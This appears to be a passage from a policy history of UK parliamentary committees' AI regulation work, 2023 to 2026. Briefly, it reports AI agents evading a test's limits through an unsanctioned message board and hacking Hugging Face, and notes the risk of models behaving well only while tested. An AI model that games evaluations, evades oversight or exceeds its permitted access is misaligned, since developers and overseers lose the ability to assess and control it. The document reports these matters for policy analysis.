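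The voluntary agreement covered only the most extreme risks, and AISI had not asked for the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Clifford said testers needed access in whatever form the public would get, so they could test a chatbot as a chatbot but would need the whole model if the company planned to publish it. AISI had also arranged for companies not to use its test questions in future versions, to avoid teaching models about the threats it was testing for.

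In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to a model, Gemini. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet given it access to their unreleased models. Donelan did not identify any models when an MP asked her in the Commons that month. In May AISI published results for five models, all already public.

The MPs said that what Politico had reported, if true, would undermine AISI's purpose. They wanted the government to list the models AISI had tested before release, summarise what it found, and say whether developers had made changes or refused to. They also wanted ministers to name any company that had denied access and publish its reasons. DSIT did not reply when Computer Weekly asked whether it had tested all the promised models.

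Naming companies was one of the MPs' best ideas. It needed no new law and would have produced the evidence for deciding whether voluntary commitments had failed. But a refusal was hard to define. Politico had reported that three companies had not yet given access, and a company could negotiate over confidentiality until its model was on sale without ever refusing. A deadline for access, such as a month before release, would have solved this problem, but the MPs did not propose one.

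Sixteen companies made further voluntary promises at a summit in Seoul that May, including one not to release models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist leading an international report on AI safety, welcomed the promises but told reporters that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

### Answers to the Twelve Challenges

In the final report, the MPs offered an answer to each of the twelve problems they had listed without solutions in August 2023. They described these answers as a "starter for ten", or first attempt. The table gives the main proposals from the report, which is on the UK Parliament's website.

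| Challenge | The MPs' answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Bias | Require independent tests before organisations use AI, and regular public figures on bias, like those on company pay gaps. |
| 2. Privacy | Regulators should publish detailed guidance, and penalise or ban uses that strike the wrong balance. |
| 3. Misrepresentation | Make it a crime to create sexual deepfakes without consent. Penalise platforms that are slow to remove election deepfakes, and hold their senior managers personally liable. |
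| 4. Access to data | Give start-ups anonymised public data, perhaps through a National Data Bank. The competition regulator should stop abuses of market power. |
| 5. Access to compute | Publish the terms on which researchers and start-ups can use public supercomputers, and study the case for a National Compute Cluster. |
| 6. Black box | Accept that some models will stay unexplainable, and concentrate on testing their outputs. |
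| 7. Open source | Keep a market with both open and closed models. Public bodies should use whichever suits the task. |
| 8. Intellectual property and copyright | Broker a licensing system for training data and a payment for past infringements. |
| 9. Liability | Publish guidance on who is liable under existing law, and settle liability in statute where appropriate. |
| 10. Employment | Review the effects on jobs and skills, and prepare people through schools and retraining. |
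| 11. International coordination | Continue the safety summits, but do not aim for a global system of governance. |
| 12. Existential | Leave this mainly to the national security services, with AISI's support, while regulators deal with present harms. |

Several of the measures the MPs wanted would need legislation, including a requirement for companies to publish figures on bias and a new criminal offence. They were therefore more cautious about a general AI law than about these measures. The government had added a deepfake offence to its Criminal Justice Bill on 15 May, but the election stopped the bill from passing.

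### The black box

The MPs thought the black box challenge might be the most far-reaching of the twelve. Public policy normally depends on people being able to see the reasons for a decision and check that they are sound. With many AI models, nobody can do this, even when the models' predictions are very good. The MPs wanted regulators to prioritise testing what models produce, while still trying to find out how they produce it.

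Output tests can reveal a great deal about a model without requiring an understanding of its inner workings. At Bletchley Park, AISI showed that a chatbot gave less ambitious advice when a question's wording suggested that the person asking was working class. Researchers discovered this just by changing the cues and comparing the answers.

Butler had put the main objection to Dawes in October, which was that by the time a regulator looks at outcomes, the harm may already have happened. Dawes said Ofcom could work back from a harm to the algorithm and then to the data behind it, and that the new online safety rules would require companies to assess risks before they launched a service. Testing before release meets much of Butler's objection, but it can miss rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who tries it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of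 never seeing that answer. Cohen had warned at the first hearing of a more serious problem, that a system clever enough to recognise a test might behave well until the test was over.

Output tests also do little for an individual. If a bank's software refuses a woman a loan, learning that it treats women fairly on average does not tell her why she was refused. The MPs wanted trained people to review such decisions and those affected to have a right to challenge them. Yet they warned in their summary that a human reviewer might be no match for a complex model. A reviewer who cannot see the model's reasons can consider the case afresh but cannot check how the model reached its decision.

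The MPs were too confident that some models "will remain unexplainable". They relied partly on an international expert report that found researchers "currently" could not explain in understandable terms how general-purpose models reached their outputs. That finding is a good reason to test outputs now, but it does not justify assuming that explanations will never improve.

### Copyright

The MPs largely sided with the musicians and actors on copyright. In summer 2023 the Intellectual Property Office, the government's copyright agency, had brought together technology companies, creative businesses and researchers to write a voluntary code, but they failed to agree. The MPs pointed out that developers had little reason to settle because they could keep using copyrighted work for free while talks were stalled.

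The MPs expected a deal to include a payment for past infringements, licences for future training and probably a new authority to run the system. They said that if developers and copyright holders could not agree, the government should impose a solution together with other countries. This threat would have made delay risky for developers as well. International cooperation mattered because a company that disliked British terms could train its models elsewhere.

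By referring to "past infringements", the MPs assumed that developers had broken the law. Courts had not settled whether they had, and the New York Times was still suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the question. The MPs also left open how to share out the money, the problem Bell had raised with UK Music in 2023. A central authority could pay artists by formula, but someone would still have to decide what the formula was.

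### Existential risk

In 2023 the MPs had taken no position on how likely AI was to threaten human life. They now said the government's assessment of "high impact but low probability" appeared to be accurate. They gave no evidence for the low probability, and the expert report they quoted found no consensus on how likely such risks were.

How much attention the risk deserves depends on its severity as well as its probability. A 1% chance of a disaster that would kill everyone in Britain equals about 680,000 deaths on average. The MPs accepted part of this reasoning, saying that governments should keep talking to experts because the consequences could be so grave. They wanted regulators to concentrate on present harms, which makes sense because a body such as the Financial Conduct Authority is not equipped to prevent an AI takeover. But this left much of the work on catastrophic risk to AISI,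 which the MPs said might not get access to the models in time.

If the danger grew, the MPs wanted governments to discuss it at meetings such as the AI safety summits. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had called for a treaty requiring developers to build an off-switch into their software. The MPs mentioned his proposal without judging it, and elsewhere said that a global system of AI governance was probably neither realistic nor desirable. That view is reasonable for recruitment software, where rules can differ between countries, but much harder to defend for a system that could escape human control, because one country's safeguards would not protect it from another's mistake.

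### Reactions

The report's caution matched what some regulators had wanted. Ofcom had told the MPs in writing that an approach without new statutory duties would be flexible and avoid clashes with existing rules, as Computer Weekly reported. Dawes feared that heavy regulation would deprive the country of some of AI's benefits, and Hayter feared that it would favour the large companies best able to cope with it. Their objections apply mainly to broad rules on companies and are weaker against a law that covers only the few developers of the most powerful models.

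The government took more than seven months to reply to the report, instead of the usual two. Its response appeared in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI): Government Response* (2025) on 10 January 2025.

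## Labour's reply and what became of the recommendations, 2024 to 2026

Labour won the election of 4 July 2024 after promising to go further on AI regulation than Clark's final report had asked. Its manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). Ministers made a similar commitment in the King's Speech that month but did not list a bill. Clark's chairmanship of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had ended with the old Parliament, and Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, became chair in the new one.

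Clark's committee had asked the next government to be ready to legislate. In January 2025 ministers replied that AI-specific legislation was required and that they would shortly publish a consultation on it, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Wiggin's *Governance of AI* quotes ministers as calling the proposed law "highly targeted". They also planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, so that its existence would no longer depend on the government of the day.

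### The January 2025 response

Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, says ministers replied to each of the 62 recommendations. But it records no answer on two of the more awkward ones, the quarterly reviews and the levy on AI companies. Whittaker and Wiggin report that ministers responded to the main requests as follows.

| The Committee's request | Result | Ministers' answer |
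|---|---|---|
| Stand ready to legislate | Accepted | The few developers of the most powerful models need binding rules. |
| Publish the criteria that would trigger a law | Unanswered | Ministers had already decided on a law. |
| Review progress every three months | Unanswered | None recorded. |
| Publish the regulatory gap analysis | Unanswered | Existing regulators are usually best placed to deal with AI. |
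| Give regulators more money | Accepted | The government would pay to build up their AI skills. |
| Consider a levy on the AI industry | Unanswered | None recorded. |
| Name developers that refuse access | Declined | Many details of AISI's work are commercially sensitive. |
| Broker a copyright licensing system | Unanswered | Work on copyright was under way elsewhere. |
| Make all public bodies report on their algorithms | Partly accepted | This is compulsory for central departments and about 85 other bodies. |

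The Committee had wanted criteria and quarterly reviews so that no government could keep delaying a law without explaining why. Both seemed unnecessary for a government that had already decided to legislate. But when the bill did not appear, MPs had no agreed test to hold ministers to and no regular date on which to ask about it.

The refusal to say more about AISI's access to models is hard to defend. Developers have good reason to keep a model's weaknesses and release date confidential, but neither reason justifies refusing to say, once a model is out, whether AISI had access to it before release. Wiggin also reports that, fourteen months after the Bletchley Park summit, AISI was still working on agreements with developers for tests before and after release. This suggests that the companies' promises at the summit had not settled the matter.

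The Committee had asked for a gap analysis showing which powers regulators lacked. Ministers replied that regulators should apply the rules in "the contexts they know better than anyone else". That does not help in fields such as recruitment, which have no regulator. Ministers also pointed to a new Regulatory Innovation Office, which helps regulators to update their rules and approve products faster. Faster approvals are useful to companies but do not show which powers are missing.

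The most practical gain came in the public sector, where few bodies had reported on their algorithms while the scheme for doing so was voluntary. Ministers now said the compulsory version was well under way, but they still only recommended the scheme to the wider public sector, which includes many bodies that make decisions about individuals.

### The missing bill

Three days later, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) set a timetable of spring 2025 for the promised consultation. It responded to fifty recommendations by Matt Clifford, Sunak's former summit representative, whom Starmer had asked for a plan within days of the election. Ministers agreed to consult on a law to protect the country from the "critical risks" of the next generation of models. They said the law would also help growth by giving businesses certainty. The rest was mostly about growth, with plans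 for data centres, public datasets and training.

Ministers also agreed with Clifford that regulators needed money. They did not say how much, and asked each department to find out before that year's Spending Review what its regulators lacked.

Clifford wanted Britain's rules on text and data mining to be at least as competitive as the EU's, and ministers replied that they had launched a consultation. His proposal conflicted with the Committee's recommendation that developers pay for both past and future use of copyrighted works, because a wider copyright exception would reduce the number of works they had to license.

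In February 2025 the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer concentrate on bias, the first of the Committee's twelve challenges.

The consultation had not begun by the end of spring. By June Peter Kyle, the Secretary of State at DSIT, was planning a broader bill for the next session that would cover copyright as well as safety. This was a poor choice if he wanted a law soon. Rules for a handful of developers could fit into a short bill, but combining them with copyright meant they had to wait for a harder dispute to be resolved. Technology companies and the creative industries had already failed once to agree on copyright.

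There was still no bill after the King's Speech that opened the 2026–27 session. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, a peer pointed out that ministers were legislating across sectors on cybersecurity but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer thought Britain was afraid of impeding growth and saw Europe as a warning.

Parliament passed some narrower measures. In 2025 it made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes of adults without consent, as the Committee had wanted. Rough also describes a power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 that lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harm from illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not used this power by mid-October. She found that the government had not introduced the legislation Labour had promised for the most powerful models.

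The consultation seems never to have appeared either. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP whose committee had by then taken over the subject, said in October 2026 that senior officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when to act. That makes it unlikely that the government had proposals ready for consultation.

In August 2023 the Committee forecast that, without a bill that autumn, a new law was unlikely before late 2025. That was optimistic by at least a year. The MPs had assumed that the obstacle was parliamentary time, but Labour had a large majority and nearly two and a half years, and did not publish even a proposal.

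### How the subject changed committees

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as Prime Minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT. Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that he had spread responsibility for technology across government. In September ministers admitted that parts of DSIT had still not been assigned to another department, Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*. Responsibility for AI went to Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior minister at DSIT. He became Minister for AI on 20 July, working in both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

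Select committees shadow government departments, so Byrne's committee, which had shadowed the old business department, took on science and technology. It was still called the Business and Trade Committee on 8 July, when it questioned Narayan for its inquiry *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Onwurah was still writing as chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 4 September. By 23 September Narayan (2026) was addressing Byrne as chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, so the handover probably happened between those two September dates.

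In July 2026, several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In her letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked the new minister, Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or the government was considering statutory requirements, a question Clark had raised earlier.

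The incident also showed a weakness in Clark's recommendations. His committee had wanted outsiders to examine models before release, but these agents did their damage during the developer's own evaluation, so an examination shortly before launch would have come too late.

### The human rights committee's report

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes MPs and peers, published its report on 14 September 2026. Its members wanted a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. In their introduction, they listed the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee among several committees that had done important work on AI, but did not name Clark's inquiry.

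The joint committee took a harder line on opaque systems than Clark's committee, which in 2024 had been prepared to accept that some models would stay unexplainable as long as somebody tested their outputs. The joint committee started with the people affected, who may not know that an organisation used AI and so have no reason to complain. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for a legal duty to disclose when and how organisations use AI systems that can significantly affect people. It also said that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" did not amount to meaningful human involvement. Clark's committee had shared that doubt but still relied on human review.

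Disclosure would tell people that there was a decision to challenge, but not why it was made. For high-risk systems, the joint committee proposed approval in advance, which would at least put the burden on the organisation that wanted to use the software.

The two committees differed most over who should regulate. Clark's committee had preferred existing regulators because they could start sooner than a new body. The joint committee wanted a single independent statutory body that could write codes of practice and punish companies. Such a body would cover the fields that have no regulator, though it would have to work alongside specialists who know medicines or finance much better. The argument that a new body would take too long was also somewhat weaker, since one set up in 2023 would have been running by then.

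On liability, the joint committee objected that large technology companies could pass responsibility to the organisations that deployed their systems. It wanted due diligence duties at every stage, with heavier duties where the risk was greater. Clark's committee had asked for guidance on the existing law first and a statute where appropriate. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the joint committee's 20 recommendations also included a ban on using technology to infer people's emotions. Marion Oswald had warned Clark's committee three years earlier that the science behind that technology was weak.

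### "Guardrails for growth"

Byrne's committee worked much faster than Clark's. It heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees on 13 October 2026, then from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then from AISI and government officials, as it explained in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The MPs agreed their first report four weeks later and published it on 18 November.

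The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the British framework that concern the most advanced models. Clark had spent more than a year asking governments for a similar list covering every regulator. The report's summary does not mention his inquiry.

Clark's MPs had proposed embarrassing companies into giving AISI access to unreleased models by naming those that refused. Byrne's MPs wanted legal powers. They pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Clark's proposal would have made such a disagreement public after the event and left the company to decide how to respond.

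This is why the new committee also listed the lack of a power to restrict or halt a model, which was not among Clark's main recommendations. Stopping a single model is more modest than the general pause his committee had dismissed in 2023. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, so an order to withdraw the model the next day achieves very little. A power to stop such a model therefore works only if somebody has examined it before release, so it is of little use without the power to demand access.

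On liability, Byrne's committee proposed a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and better redress for people who suffer it. Like the joint committee, it wanted the companies that build the models to bear much more responsibility than Clark's committee had proposed.

The MPs acknowledged that most of the leading models come from firms in the United States and China, which they described as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". Britain could keep a model off its own market, but it could not easily control what an American company did with the model in the company's laboratory. The MPs counted weak controls on training and internal use among their ten gaps, and this may be the hardest for a British law to close. They also wanted an international convention.

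By convention, the government has until 18 January 2027 to reply to Byrne's committee. Its reply to the joint committee was due on 14 November 2026 and does not seem to have appeared by early December.

### Why ministers still would not legislate

In a September letter to Byrne, Narayan had kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He was more definite at Labour's conference soon afterwards. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan argued Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

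John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed work can infringe copyright, but infringement is unlikely to be a crime, and the usual consequence is that the owners sue. That does little to restrain foreign developers, as Getty Images' case against Stability AI shows. Getty dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain. Even if Narayan were right, his argument would apply only to models built in Britain, and the ones that worried Byrne's committee came from abroad.

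His remarks also suggest that the Committee's copyright recommendation had not been carried out. Rights holders still had the law as it stood in 2024, but not the licensing system that Clark's committee had wanted the government to broker.

Burnham sounded far more worried than his minister. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. Sunak had told the same committee in 2023 that much could be done without legislation. Burnham cited a letter in which AISI said that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). AISI was highly uncertain, but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

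His answer was an agreement among the G20 countries, which Britain will chair in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wanted developers to report incidents quickly and independent experts to check how they managed risks. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI and offered companies AISI's help in evaluating their models, but he did not announce a bill on frontier AI. If the G20 did agree on independent checks, Britain would still need a way to make companies submit to them, which a voluntary offer would not provide.

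Six days later the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests. He argued on the BBC that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it regulated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Ministers had told MPs in January 2025 that a law was required, although the leading developers were based overseas then too.

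The risk Reynolds described is real for some kinds of law, but it is a better argument against a power to stop models than against a legal right to examine them. Britain is a fairly small market, and a company facing a slow or unpredictable approval process might launch its model there late, or not at all. AISI already tests models when companies agree to it, so making the same test compulsory would add little burden for a cooperative developer, unless it took longer or the government could act on the result.
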